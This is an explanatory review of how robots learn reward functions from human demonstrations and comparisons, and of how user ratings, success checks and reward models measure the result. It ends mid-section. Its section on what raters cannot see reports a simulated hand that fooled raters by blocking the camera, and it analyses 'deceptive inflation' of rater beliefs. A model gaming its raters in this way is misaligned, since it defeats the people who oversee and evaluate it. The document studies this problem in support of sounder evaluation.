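# User-Rated Task Success and the Quality of Learned Robot Rewards

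## How a robot learns a reward function from people

In robotics, reward learning is a family of methods that use people's input to estimate what a robot should do. People demonstrate a task, or compare or score the robot's attempts, and a learning algorithm turns their input into a reward function, which assigns a number to what the robot does. The robot then trains to make that number as large as possible. To find out whether the training worked, researchers often ask users who have watched the robot whether it did the task well.

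Engineers can also write the reward function by hand, but a hand-written rule seldom covers every situation. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, recall two failures in which the training worked but the rule was wrong. A simulated robot meant to slide a block across a table learned to slide the whole table. A simulated car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles instead of driving down the road.

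### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot arm at a table has to bring its gripper to a marked spot, and a box stands in the way. The user wants the gripper to reach the spot, but also wants the arm to keep clear of the box and stay low, so that it does not knock things over.

The state describes the scene at one moment by giving the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the gripper, box and goal. An action is a command to the motors. Each action leads to a new state, and the sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory, usually written ξ. Roboticists also call a run on the robot a rollout. A policy is a rule that takes the current state and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. Unlike a trajectory, which covers one run with the box in one place, a policy also determines what the arm does when the box is somewhere else.

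The reward at step t is a number, r_t. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35 percent as much as an immediate one. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the runs the policy would produce. It uses an average because motors and contacts vary from run to run. Many robot projects simplify further by giving a single reward for the whole run.

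The optimiser is the planner or training algorithm that turns a reward into behaviour. A planner searches for one good trajectory in a given scene, while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a policy over many attempts. In this basic set-up, the reward is the optimiser's only information about what the user wants. If the reward leaves out the box, the arm may well go through it.

### The reward as a weighted sum

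A common way to write a reward that people can teach is as a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of the trajectory. For a reaching arm, Palan and colleagues use the gripper's average distance to the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance to the box. The reward of a trajectory is then

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + w₃Φ₃(ξ)

where Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for the trajectory and w is the list of weights. In the general formula each Φ adds up a feature over all the steps; an average is the same sum divided by the number of steps. The sign of a weight sets whether more of the feature is good or bad, and its size sets how much the feature counts against the others. Distance to the goal and height should get negative weights here, and distance to the box a positive one.

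In an invented example with distances measured in tens of centimetres, a straight path has the features (3, 2, 1) because the arm is on average 30 cm from the goal, 20 cm above the table and 10 cm from the box. A detour has the features (4, 2, 3). A hurried user with weights (−0.9, −0.2, 0.3) gives the straight path a reward of −2.8 and the detour −3.1, and so prefers the straight path. A careful user with weights (−0.5, −0.2, 0.8) gives them −1.1 and 0, and prefers the detour. Both users want the arm to reach the goal and miss the box, but they differ in how much farther from the goal they will let the arm go to keep it away from the box.

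Doubling all the weights doubles every score but does not change the order of the trajectories. Palan and colleagues therefore limit w to a length of at most 1, as do Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) in *Asking Smarter Questions*, which uses the same linear form. Once the features are fixed, learning the reward means estimating w, which is three numbers for the arm.

The choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, as *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out. If the arm is carrying coffee and no feature measures the tilt of the cup, no setting of the three weights can penalize spilling, however much feedback the user gives. Engineers usually code the features by hand and keep them fixed during learning. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes designing good features as a hard problem.

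### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. For example, a person steers a robot arm past a box, and the algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the movement. The method is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behaviour from it.

Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour equally good. Learning algorithms therefore need a further assumption to choose among them.

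One widespread assumption is that people act roughly, but not exactly, in line with their own reward. Palan and colleagues write the probability that a person with weights w demonstrates the trajectory ξ as

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β w · Φ(ξ))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Trajectories with a higher reward are more probable, and β sets how much more. The person moves at random when β = 0 and almost always produces the best trajectory when β is very large. The algorithm first treats all weight vectors of length at most 1 as equally likely, then shifts probability towards those under which the demonstrations score well. It produces a distribution over plausible weights rather than a single guess.

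But demonstrations can mislead. Steering a jointed arm from a keyboard is awkward, so a wide swing around the box may result from poor control rather than a preference for keeping away from it. People may also want a robot to behave differently than they do. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people did not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they drive. Limited attention can distort demonstrations too. In an example from Merker and colleagues, someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a kitchen steers well clear of the hot stove but fails to keep the knife consistently away from people. An algorithm that assumes this demonstration accurately reflects the person's preferences will underestimate how much distance to people matters.

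### Learning from comparisons

In preference-based learning the person only has to watch and choose. The robot shows two trajectories, A and B, and the person picks the better one. The usual formula for the choice, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A chosen | w) = exp(β w · Φ(A)) / [exp(β w · Φ(A)) + exp(β w · Φ(B))]

The probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. As A's reward rises above B's, the probability approaches 1, and it does so faster when β is large. The model therefore allows for mistakes, which are most likely when the two options are nearly equally good.

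In the invented example, with β = 1, the careful user picks the detour 75 percent of the time and the hurried user 43 percent. Suppose the algorithm considers only these two users and starts with even odds. If the person picks the detour, the probability that they are the careful user rises from 50 to about 64 percent. This is a small gain, and a real algorithm has to search a continuous range of weights rather than two candidates.

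For this reason, many systems choose which questions to ask. Merker and colleagues select the pair of trajectories whose comparison should most reduce the uncertainty about w. They also generalize the choice formula by giving each feature its own β. If the person is not attending to a feature, its β is zero and the feature drops out of the calculation. The standard formula cannot represent this kind of inattention because it treats errors as random noise, whereas a person who never looks at the gripper's height will make the same error every time.

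Demonstrations and comparisons also combine well, because both are evidence about the same weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) sets out a general method for combining them. A demonstration provides much more information than a comparison, but that information is less accurate and uneven in quality. On a simulated reaching arm, Palan and colleagues found that one demonstration followed by ten comparisons estimated the weights as accurately as twenty comparisons alone.

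### Reward models that take video as input

A short list of distances is enough for a reaching arm. Such a list is harder to write for folding a towel, and a general-purpose robot would need a new one for each task. Many recent systems replace the list with a reward model, a neural network that takes in a video of the robot and a written instruction and outputs a judgement. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for judging robot behaviour with large pretrained networks and sorts them by what they estimate. This can be whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or how much time or future reward remains. Some models return several of these estimates.

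*RoboJev* (2026) describes a model that judges only success. The model receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the attempt and the last image from each additional camera. It computes one score for the answer "true" and one for "false", and a formula much like the choice model above converts them into a probability that the robot had completed the instruction by the end. Dropped objects and unfinished attempts count as failures. An arm that stops just short of the marked spot should therefore get a low probability, although a progress model would give it a high score. Among models that measure progress, RoboReward grades a whole attempt from 1 to 5, while the model in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) returns progress and success for every frame and can also compare two videos.

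People still provide much of the information used to learn reward functions, though they work less directly with the robot. Their demonstrations and labels of success or failure become training data, often pooled from many laboratories. Some labels require no human judgement. A common method that takes little effort marks the task as half done at the midpoint of a successful demonstration, which equates progress with elapsed time.

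### From feedback to rating

Whatever form the reward takes, the work usually runs through the same chain:

human feedback → learned reward → optimiser → policy → rollout → user rating

Palan and colleagues (2019) trained policies in simulation on the learned rewards, then ran three trajectories per system on a physical Fetch robot's arm and asked users to rate them. They trained the policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in limited steps and needs a steady supply of new attempts. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that this makes PPO a good match for simulation, where attempts are easy to generate.

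Users never see the learned reward, which comes near the start of this chain. They rate a few movements at the end of it, and every step in between affects those movements. An arm with an excellent reward can get a poor rating because training stopped too early or because the real motors behave differently from the simulated ones. A good rating is also possible when the reward's weight on the box is badly wrong, if the box happens to be out of the way. Liang and colleagues make the same point about success rates in their survey: a policy's performance reflects the reward model, the learning algorithm and the control system together.

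A simpler test would compare the learned reward directly with the true reward, the scoring rule that captures what the user wants. Researchers can do this in simulation because they choose the true reward themselves. Palan and colleagues pick a list of weights for the true reward and have a program stand in for the person, giving demonstrations and answering comparisons according to those weights. The learning algorithm receives only the demonstrations and the answers. The experimenters then compare the learned weights with the ones they picked.

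With a real user, there are no known true weights to compare the learned weights with. Someone who dislikes seeing the gripper close to the box cannot report that the dislike has a weight of 0.8, and no instrument measures it. Arora and Doshi point out that this limits one standard error measure, the value lost by following the learned policy. Computing it requires the true reward, so it is useful mainly while a method is still under development.

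Merker and colleagues partly got around this in a study with 12 participants. They told the participants what to want: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. Because the experimenters had set the true weights, they could score the learned ones. However, the scores measured how well the robot recovered assigned preferences, and the same people might weigh keeping the mug upright against avoiding the laptop quite differently at home.

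Their participants also watched the trajectories in simulation rather than on a robot. Running arbitrary motions on a physical arm is unsafe, and a safety filter would remove the bad behaviour that people need to see to be able to reject it.

Even safe rollouts take time, wear out equipment and need supervision, and a failed attempt can break something. One robot makes one attempt at a time, and a person often has to put every object back and write down the result, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes. In *ScaleEvals*, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) measured 14.8 rollouts an hour when this is done by hand, with about four hours of active human work per 100 rollouts. A study that shows 15 users three rollouts from each of two systems needs 90 rollouts for a single scene, or about six hours at that rate.

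Samples are small as a result. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual range for manipulation tasks at 10 to 60 trials. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, found that 13 recent papers on robot policies that follow written instructions typically used 10 to 20 rollouts per condition, and that none gave a confidence interval. Of the 113 papers on robot hands that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) covers, 89 include a test on a real robot, and 19 of those do not state how many times the robot ran. The number matters at this scale because seven successes in ten rollouts are compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere between about 40 and 89 percent.

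## What a user's rating of task success measures

A count such as seven successes in ten also depends on what the experimenter asked people to judge. Studies of robot behaviour collect at least four kinds of judgement, and the same rollout can score well on one and badly on another.

### Four kinds of rating

A binary success label records whether the robot completed the task, and the success rate is the share of rollouts labeled successful. A partial-progress score gives credit for completing part of a task, such as on a scale from 0 to 100. A preference records which of two rollouts the person thinks is better. Users can also rate how much they agree with a statement such as "the robot did what I wanted", as in the questionnaire for the Fetch arm in Palan and colleagues' study.

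Success labels and progress scores are about the task, while the last kind of judgement is about the user. If the arm in the earlier example goes straight to the marked spot, close to the box but without touching it, both the hurried and the careful user would label the run a success and give it full progress. If they then watch the detour, the careful user will tend to prefer it and the hurried user will tend to prefer the direct run. The careful user may also say that the direct run was not what they wanted, and neither user would be mistaken.

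Ratings also diverge on recordings of real robots. In *RoboGrade*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,301 such recordings from 23 sources, covering 15 types of robot. For each recording, they noted whether the robot completed the task, which steps it achieved, and whether it caused harm (an unintended event such as a drop, collision or spill) or had to retry a step.

They combine these records into a quality score from 0 to 5. A completed task starts at 5 points, and an incomplete one starts at 4 times the fraction of steps achieved. A run loses half a point for minor harm and 2 points for severe harm. It also loses half a point for one or two retries, or a full point for three or more. An incomplete run loses another point if the robot could no longer finish without help. A run that completes the task or achieves any step gets at least 1 point.

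| Rollout | Success label | Steps achieved | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places three rings, after dropping one on the table and picking it up again | Yes | All | 4 |
| Places two rings and drops the other within reach | No | 5 of 6 | 2.83 |
| Places two rings and drops the other off the table | No | 5 of 6 | 1 |
| Puts a remote control in a drawer but leaves the drawer open | No | 3 of 4 | 3 |

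A success rate treats the last three runs as identical. A progress score separates the drawer run from the ring runs, but it doesn't distinguish a ring on the table from a ring on the floor. The quality score does, but only because its designers decided how heavily to penalize a lost ring. They tuned the penalties using people's reactions to a sample of scores, and the right penalties might well differ between a factory and a family kitchen.

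### Equal progress, different preferences

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) collected progress scores and preferences for the same runs. Evaluators at seven universities used a common set-up, a Franka robot arm on a movable table with cameras, and chose their own scenes and tasks. For each comparison, a central server drew two policies at random from a pool of seven without revealing which they were. The evaluator ran both in turn from closely matched starting positions, gave each run a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the policy they preferred, and explained the choice in writing. The study covers 612 double-blind comparisons.

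In 11 percent of them, the preference and the progress scores disagreed. Either the scores were equal and the evaluator still preferred one policy, or the two judgements pointed in opposite directions. The written reasons show what the equal scores had missed:

- Both policies moved a computer mouse as instructed. One did so at the first attempt, while the other seemed to drop the mouse early and had to pick it up again.
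- Both took an object out of a bowl, which earned the full score. The evaluator preferred the policy that put it down on the table beside the bowl, because that was the more natural thing to do.
- Both picked up a cup they should have pushed, then set it down. One arm went back to its starting pose and the other kept grabbing at the cup.
- Both nearly solved a task, but one moved decisively and the other got there "by chance after multiple attempts".
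- Neither put a cloth on a screwdriver. One at least left the cloth near a banana on the table, and the other left it close to neither object.

Some of these reasons concern the quality of the movement, such as speed and hesitation. Others concern what the robot did after finishing, or a near miss that the evaluator noticed but did not count in the score. Atreya and colleagues let each evaluator decide what made a policy preferable, so a preference does not have one fixed meaning across the data.

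The study cannot show whether preferences or progress scores rank policies better. Its reference ranking came from running all seven policies on every task, 4,284 rollouts in all, and averaging their progress scores. Rankings built from the preferences and from the progress scores in the paired comparisons both came close to this reference. But because the reference is based only on progress scores, it cannot reflect anything that only preferences capture. The authors recommend reporting both preferences and progress scores.

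### What happens inside a success

About 58 percent of the runs in RoboGrade completed their task. Of these successes, 38.9 percent included harm, a retry or both. In 61.2 percent of the failures, the robot completed some of the steps, and in 90.7 percent it could still have finished from where it stopped.

The share of flawed successes is a rough figure, because a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote the first version of the labels. People then reviewed half of the recordings. They checked 756 that looked doubtful, for example because the model was unsure or contradicted itself, and changed the harm label in nearly 18 percent of those. In a random sample of 400 others they left every label alone 90 percent of the time. They could see the model's answers while reviewing, which probably raised the agreement. Harm is also a hard thing for models to judge from video. Of eleven other models that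 Navasardyan and colleagues tested against the finished labels, the best had a balanced accuracy of 89.7 percent on task completion but only 57.1 percent on the severity of harm. (Balanced accuracy gives rare and common answers equal weight.)

The detail that a success rating leaves out can affect how a robot trained on the recordings behaves. In a simulated task of putting objects in a basket, Navasardyan and colleagues trained one policy on randomly chosen successful runs and another on the runs with the highest quality scores. With the smallest training set, the policy trained on random runs succeeded in 91.4 percent of tests and caused harm in 40.1 percent, compared with 95.9 percent and 31.9 percent for the policy trained on the highest-scoring runs. With four times as much data, the difference in harm rates shrank to about 2 percentage points.

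It is less clear whether people mind a clumsy success. Navasardyan and colleagues compared preferences from RoboArena with their quality score, which counts progress and penalizes retries and minor harm. When evaluators called two successful runs equally good, the quality score tied in only 35 percent of cases, against 83 percent for a score that counts progress alone. Evaluators had mostly ignored the retries and minor harm that separated the two runs. When they did prefer one of two successful runs with equal progress, adding the penalties raised agreement with their choice from 20 to 70 percent.

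In a separate test, two annotators each compared 200 pairs of runs. They agreed with each other on 88 percent of the pairs and with the quality score on about 80 percent. Some of the disagreement with the score came from speed, which the score does not measure directly, and some came from annotators overlooking brief retries or harmful events.

### Where success begins

When one run in a RoboArena pair succeeded and the other failed, the quality score matched the evaluator's preference 91 percent of the time. The remaining disagreements came from different definitions of success. An evaluator could count a task as done once the robot lifted the object, even if the robot then dropped it. This fits the evaluators' instructions, which were to score the maximum progress a policy reached. Navasardyan and colleagues require the goal to hold at the end of the recording, so they count the same run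 as a failure.

A success rule in a simulator still needs a threshold, even though the simulator records the exact position of every object and can apply the same rule to every run. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that measures how far a run is from that threshold. The tool gives each requirement a margin, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. If a task has several requirements, the tool uses the smallest margin, and if a condition has to hold for a period, it uses the smallest margin during that period.

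They applied it to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. In one task, the robot has to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. In two runs, the pudding ended up in much the same place, slightly inside the basket and away from its middle, but one run passed by 0.056 mm and the other failed by 14.9 mm. The success rate treats these two runs as being as different as one in which the pudding lands well inside the basket and one in which the robot puts a juice carton there instead.

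Thresholds can also change a comparison between policies. In another task, the robot must put two mugs on two plates, and the simulator counts a run as a success only if the centre of each mug is less than 30 mm from the centre of its plate. The policy VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 runs and the policy π0.5 in 45. All five failures missed the threshold by less than 4 mm, with both mugs resting on their plates. A person judging by the instruction would probably have passed them, which would raise π0.5's success rate from 90 to 100 percent and remove the difference.

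Whether a run counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. The simulator stops a run at the first instant when the goal holds. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let the robot continue for one more second after 47 successful runs of a third policy on the same mug task. The goal held throughout that second in only 16 of them. In one run, the mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again. Some of the other 31 runs might have ended well a little later, but a viewer who saw the extra second could reasonably decline to call them successful.

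People often judge task success better than a simulator's built-in checks do. In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the success checks in RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen, with human labels for 6,500 runs. The checks agreed with the labels 69 percent of the time. They passed 22 percent of the runs that people called failures and rejected 37 percent of those that people called successes. One check passed a mug lying on its side because it was near the coffee dispenser. Another passed a robot that had turned a stove knob up when told to lower the heat, because the knob was still within the low range. A second annotator relabelled 1,000 of the runs and agreed with the first on 95.4 percent of them.

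### How reward models compare with human rankings

If ratings and learned rewards measured the same thing, they would put rollouts in the same order. Navasardyan and colleagues asked a reviewer to rank runs of the same task from best to worst, and compared the ranking with the scores of the reward models Robometer and RoboReward. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *BOT-Scale*, using the average ratings of eight people and including RoboJev.

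| Study | Reward model | All runs | Successes only | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navasardyan and colleagues | Robometer | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Navasardyan and colleagues | RoboReward | 0.41 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Xue and colleagues | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.06 | – |
| Xue and colleagues | RoboJev | 0.49 | 0.08 | – |

The first two rows are based on very little data. One reviewer ranked 10 to 15 runs for each of three tasks, and the columns for successes and failures use only some of those runs. If each task had six successes, the average correlation over the three tasks would typically be about 0.26 away from zero even if a model's order were unrelated to the reviewer's, so the value of 0.22 could be due to chance. The same reviewer's ranking of successes had a correlation of 0.78 with an order that put the runs with the fewest retries first, which is less likely to be due to chance.

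Xue and colleagues used 800 simulated runs of ten tasks, 505 of them successful, so their figures are much more reliable. They show the same drop, with both reward models agreeing somewhat with human ratings across all runs but hardly at all among the successful ones. Most of the overall agreement comes from distinguishing success from failure, as expected from RoboJev's design.

The videos contain the information that the reward models' scores don't reflect. Xue and colleagues also built a scorer that deducts points for seven kinds of fault, such as poor placement or an unsteady hold on an object. Among successful runs, its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.59. The comparison is uneven, because this scorer was trained on labelled faults from the same set of tasks and the reward models were not.

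### What raters cannot see

A person can only rate what is visible. Mensah and Kress-Gazit checked the contact forces in a task where the robot turns on a stove and puts a pot on it. Two policies together succeeded in 99 of 100 runs. In 89 of those successes, the force on the robot while a finger pressed the stove button went above 140 newtons, a limit based on a standard for robots that work beside people. Most of these were brief peaks, and a looser rule that allowed short peaks left 27 violations. Someone watching a video would have no direct way to tell which runs had violations. *SafeStage* (2026), a safety test for robot arms, uses human labels as a check on visible behaviour and not as an error-free physical record, since brief contacts and small violations of clearance are hard to see.

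OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a project with DeepMind that learned rewards from people's comparisons of short video clips. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to block the camera's view of the object without taking hold of it. To raters, this looked the same as a real grasp because the flat image had few depth cues. The researchers solved the problem in this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

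In the accompanying paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), people compared clips lasting one or two seconds. They could also answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. To account for mistakes, the algorithm assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answered at random. This assumption covers careless errors but not an illusion that consistently fools people, and people who are fooled see no reason to say they cannot compare the clips.

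Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, later worked out what happens in general when people rate behaviour they only partly observe. Write G(ξ) for the true return of a trajectory ξ. The rater sees only an observation of it, such as a camera image, and forms a belief about what really happened. They then judge the trajectory by its apparent return, G_obs(ξ), which is the average of the true returns of all the trajectories they think possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. The gap can go either way:

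overestimation = max(0, G_obs(ξ) − G(ξ))

underestimation = max(0, G(ξ) − G_obs(ξ))

An algorithm that takes the rater's choices at face value will learn G_obs instead of G.

In an invented version of the grasping case, a real grasp is worth 10 and no grasp is worth 0. When the hand covers the object, the rater is 80 percent sure that the robot has a grip, so the run looks worth 8 whether or not it does. The robot can try to grasp the object, which works 7 times in 10 and otherwise fails in full view. It can hover in front of the object without grasping it. Or it can try to grasp the object and, if that works, hold it up to the camera, which removes all doubt but takes time worth 1 point.

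| Behaviour | Average true return | Average apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 7 | 5.6 |
| Hover in front of the object | 0 | 8 |
| Grasp and show the object | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Hovering looks best to the rater but achieves nothing. If the rater is more suspicious and gives only a 30 percent chance that a covered object is in the hand's grip, hovering looks worth 3 and a plain grasp 2.1, and showing the object looks better than either. Showing the object is actually much better than hovering but worse than a plain grasp.

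Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, where the policy raises its apparent return while raters overestimate its true return more. They call the second overjustification, where the policy gives up true return to keep raters from underestimating it. They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever no policy that looks best is actually best, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the rater and does not require the robot to intend anything.

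Asking more questions does not always help. Lang and colleagues also consider a learner that knows exactly what the rater believes and has unlimited comparisons. If raters only ever see the covered object, their answers determine only the average 0.8 × (value of a grasp) + 0.2 × (value of hovering). Values of 10 and 0 give an average of 8, but so do values of 5 and 20, so raters would answer every comparison the same way in both cases, even though hovering is the better behaviour in the second. In other cases, the observations contain enough information to recover the true return up to a constant, which does not affect which behaviour is best.

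The proofs assume that raters hold definite beliefs and choose in line with them, apart from random error. The experiments were small simulations in which an assistant installed software and the rater read its log, and none involved a robot. Accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three out of four cases where the standard method had failed. Doing this with real people would require knowing what each person assumes about the parts of a scene they cannot see.

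The theory concerns feedback for training, but a rating at the end of a study has the same weakness. If the people who test the finished robot watch from the same angle as the people who taught it, they will also give a hovering hand a good rating.

### Which errors more raters remove

Human ratings are usually quite consistent. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) reports 85 percent agreement on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, between two engineers who used written criteria to sort 908 successful runs into high, medium and low quality. For *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored each run from 1 to 10, and each expert's ranking correlated with the others' at an average of 0.91.

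Averaging removes errors that raters make independently of each other. If the correlation between single raters is r, the standard formula for the reliability of an average over k raters is

reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Xue and colleagues measured r at 0.821. The formula then gives 0.90 for two raters, 0.95 for four and 0.97 for eight, and a ninth adds only 0.003. In RoboGrade, two annotators agreed 88 percent of the time. If every pair had a correct answer and the two annotators made independent mistakes equally often, each would be wrong about 6 percent of the time, and a majority of three such annotators about 1 percent.

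Some disagreements between raters reflect different preferences rather than mistakes. If half the raters want the robot to work quickly and half want it to work carefully, a large panel gives a precise estimate of the average opinion, but possibly no rater holds that opinion. If a robot learned its reward from one user who prefers careful work, that user needs to rate it.

When each rater is more likely to miss an event than notice it, adding raters makes a majority vote less likely to catch it. If each rater has a 30 percent chance of noticing a brief collision, a majority of three raters will notice it 22 percent of the time, and a majority of nine only 10 percent. If one report is enough to trigger a second look at the video, nine raters will catch the collision 96 percent of the time, but there will also be more false alarms. Navasardyan and colleagues, whose annotators missed retries,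 similarly suggest that recording such events separately can capture details that people overlook in a general comparison.

Adding raters does not correct an error they all share. If each rating is the sum of the run's quality, a shared error and a personal error, averaging nine raters cuts the typical personal error to a third but leaves the shared error unchanged. The formula for reliability cannot detect the shared error because it only measures how well raters agree, and people who fall for the same illusion tend to agree. Raters can also share an error because no camera shows a force, or because the instructions let them count a dropped object as a success. To correct these errors, the experimenter must change what raters see or what they are asked, such as by adding a second camera behind the hand or a rule that the object must still be in place when the run ends.

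## What makes a learned reward function good

When researchers know the true reward, as in a simulation, they can measure how close the learned weights are to the true ones, or how much true reward the robot collects when it follows the learned weights. With a real user, they can instead test how well the learned reward predicts that user's later choices. These measures often give different results, and a user's rating of the finished behaviour is closest to the measure of collected reward.

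### Formulas for the three standards

Weight alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights w′ and the true weights w*:

alignment = (w′ · w*) / (‖w′‖ ‖w*‖)

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, treated as an arrow. Alignment is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Some studies use the mean squared error, which averages the squared differences over the n weights:

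squared error = (1/n) Σ (w′ᵢ − w*ᵢ)²

Suppose the careful user from the earlier example, with weights (−0.5, −0.2, 0.8), teaches the arm, but the algorithm learns the hurried user's weights, (−0.9, −0.2, 0.3). The alignment is 0.78 and the squared error is 0.14. If the algorithm had instead learned twice the careful user's weights, the arm would behave as that user wants and the alignment would be 1, but the squared error would be 0.31. Squared error is therefore useful only if both sets of weights have the same scale. *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances* raises a similar objection for rewards of any form, and researchers have designed distances between whole reward functions to avoid the problem.

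The second standard concerns behaviour. Let ξ′ be the best trajectory under the learned weights in some scene, and ξ* the best under the true weights. The true weights score both:

regret = w* · Φ(ξ*) − w* · Φ(ξ′)

relative reward = [w* · Φ(ξ′)] / [w* · Φ(ξ*)]

A regret of 0 or a relative reward of 1 means the robot's trajectory is as good as any available. If all rewards are negative, researchers invert the ratio so that 1 is still the best value. If rewards can be positive or negative, researchers have to rescale them before calculating the ratio. In the example, with the hurried user's weights, the arm takes the straight path. The careful user scores that path at −1.1 and the detour at 0, so the regret is 1.1, but the ratio is meaningless without rescaling.

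Both formulas assume that the planner finds the best trajectory for the weights it receives. When a robot trains a policy instead, a low score can also come from failed training, as Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) note in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*.

To test predictions, researchers hold back some of a person's comparisons during learning. Held-out choice accuracy is the share of these in which the learned reward gives the higher score to the option the person picked. Log-likelihood also takes account of how confident each prediction was:

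log-likelihood = Σ log P(the person's answer to question k | w′)

Values closer to zero are better. If the person picks the detour, the careful user's weights give that choice a 75 percent probability and add −0.29 to the sum, while the hurried user's weights give it 43 percent and add −0.85. Even the true weights would predict this comparison wrongly a quarter of the time, because the person sometimes picks the worse option. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore below 100 percent, and researchers rarely know what it is.

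| Measure | Best value | Needs the true reward? | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alignment | 1 | Yes | Direction of the weights |
| Squared error | 0 | Yes | Direction and scale of the weights |
| Relative reward | 1 | Yes | Weights, scene and planner |
| Regret | 0 | Yes | Weights, their scale, scene and planner |
| Held-out choice accuracy | Set by the person's consistency | No | Weights and the comparisons held back |
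| Log-likelihood | Set by the person's consistency | No | Weights, the comparisons and the assumed model of choice |

### Two estimates with the same alignment

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) raises two objections to alignment. Alignment does not account for the planner, which may produce the same path despite an error in the weights, or a poor path from a small error. It is also the same in every scene, so it cannot show whether preferences learned in one scene produce good behaviour in another. In a test of 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car, the errors in the weights were spread evenly over the whole range, but the errors in path cost clustered at a few values because many different weights led to much the same path.

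Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) develop both objections in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, starting with a small example. A robot crosses a flat area at constant speed along Dubins paths, which consist of straight lines and circular arcs. The planner can vary the turning radius within limits and considers two features, path length and jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and here it represents discomfort or risk. Both features are penalties, so all rewards are negative and values closer to zero are better.

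The user's true weights on length and jerk are (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A is (0.4, 0.6) and puts too much weight on jerk, while estimate B is (0.6, 0.4) and puts too much on length. Both have a squared error of 0.01 and an alignment of 0.98, or an angle of about 11 degrees. The planner then uses each set of weights in two scenes with different goal locations.

| Scene | Weights given to the planner | True reward | Relative reward | Regret |
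|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User's own | −5.84 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Estimate A | −5.92 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 1 | Estimate B | −6.36 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 2 | User's own | −3.39 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Estimate A | −3.56 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 2 | Estimate B | −3.39 | 1 | 0 |

(The published table has 0.1 for the relative reward of B in scene 2. This must be a misprint for 1, since B's reward equals the best possible and the same row shows a regret of 0.)

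In scene 1, B loses more than six times as much reward as A. In scene 2, B loses none and A is the worse estimate. Alignment and squared error do not distinguish the two estimates in either scene. Relative reward does, but someone who measured it in only one scene would choose the estimate that does worse in the other.

A user rating has the same limitation as relative reward. B's path in scene 2 is as good as the best one available, so a user's rating of it could not reveal the error in the weights that causes a loss of 0.52 in scene 1.

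The results vary so much because the reward a robot collects does not change smoothly with its weights. Wilde and Alonso-Mora give the example of planning a path around an obstacle, where a wide range of weights leads to the same tight path around one side. Once the weight on length is high enough, the planner switches to the other side. An error in the weights within that range does not reduce the reward collected, but near the switch even a tiny error can reduce it a lot.

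### Why neither score gives a guarantee

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two worst-case results. The first is that there is no limit to how much reward the robot can lose unless the alignment is exactly 1.

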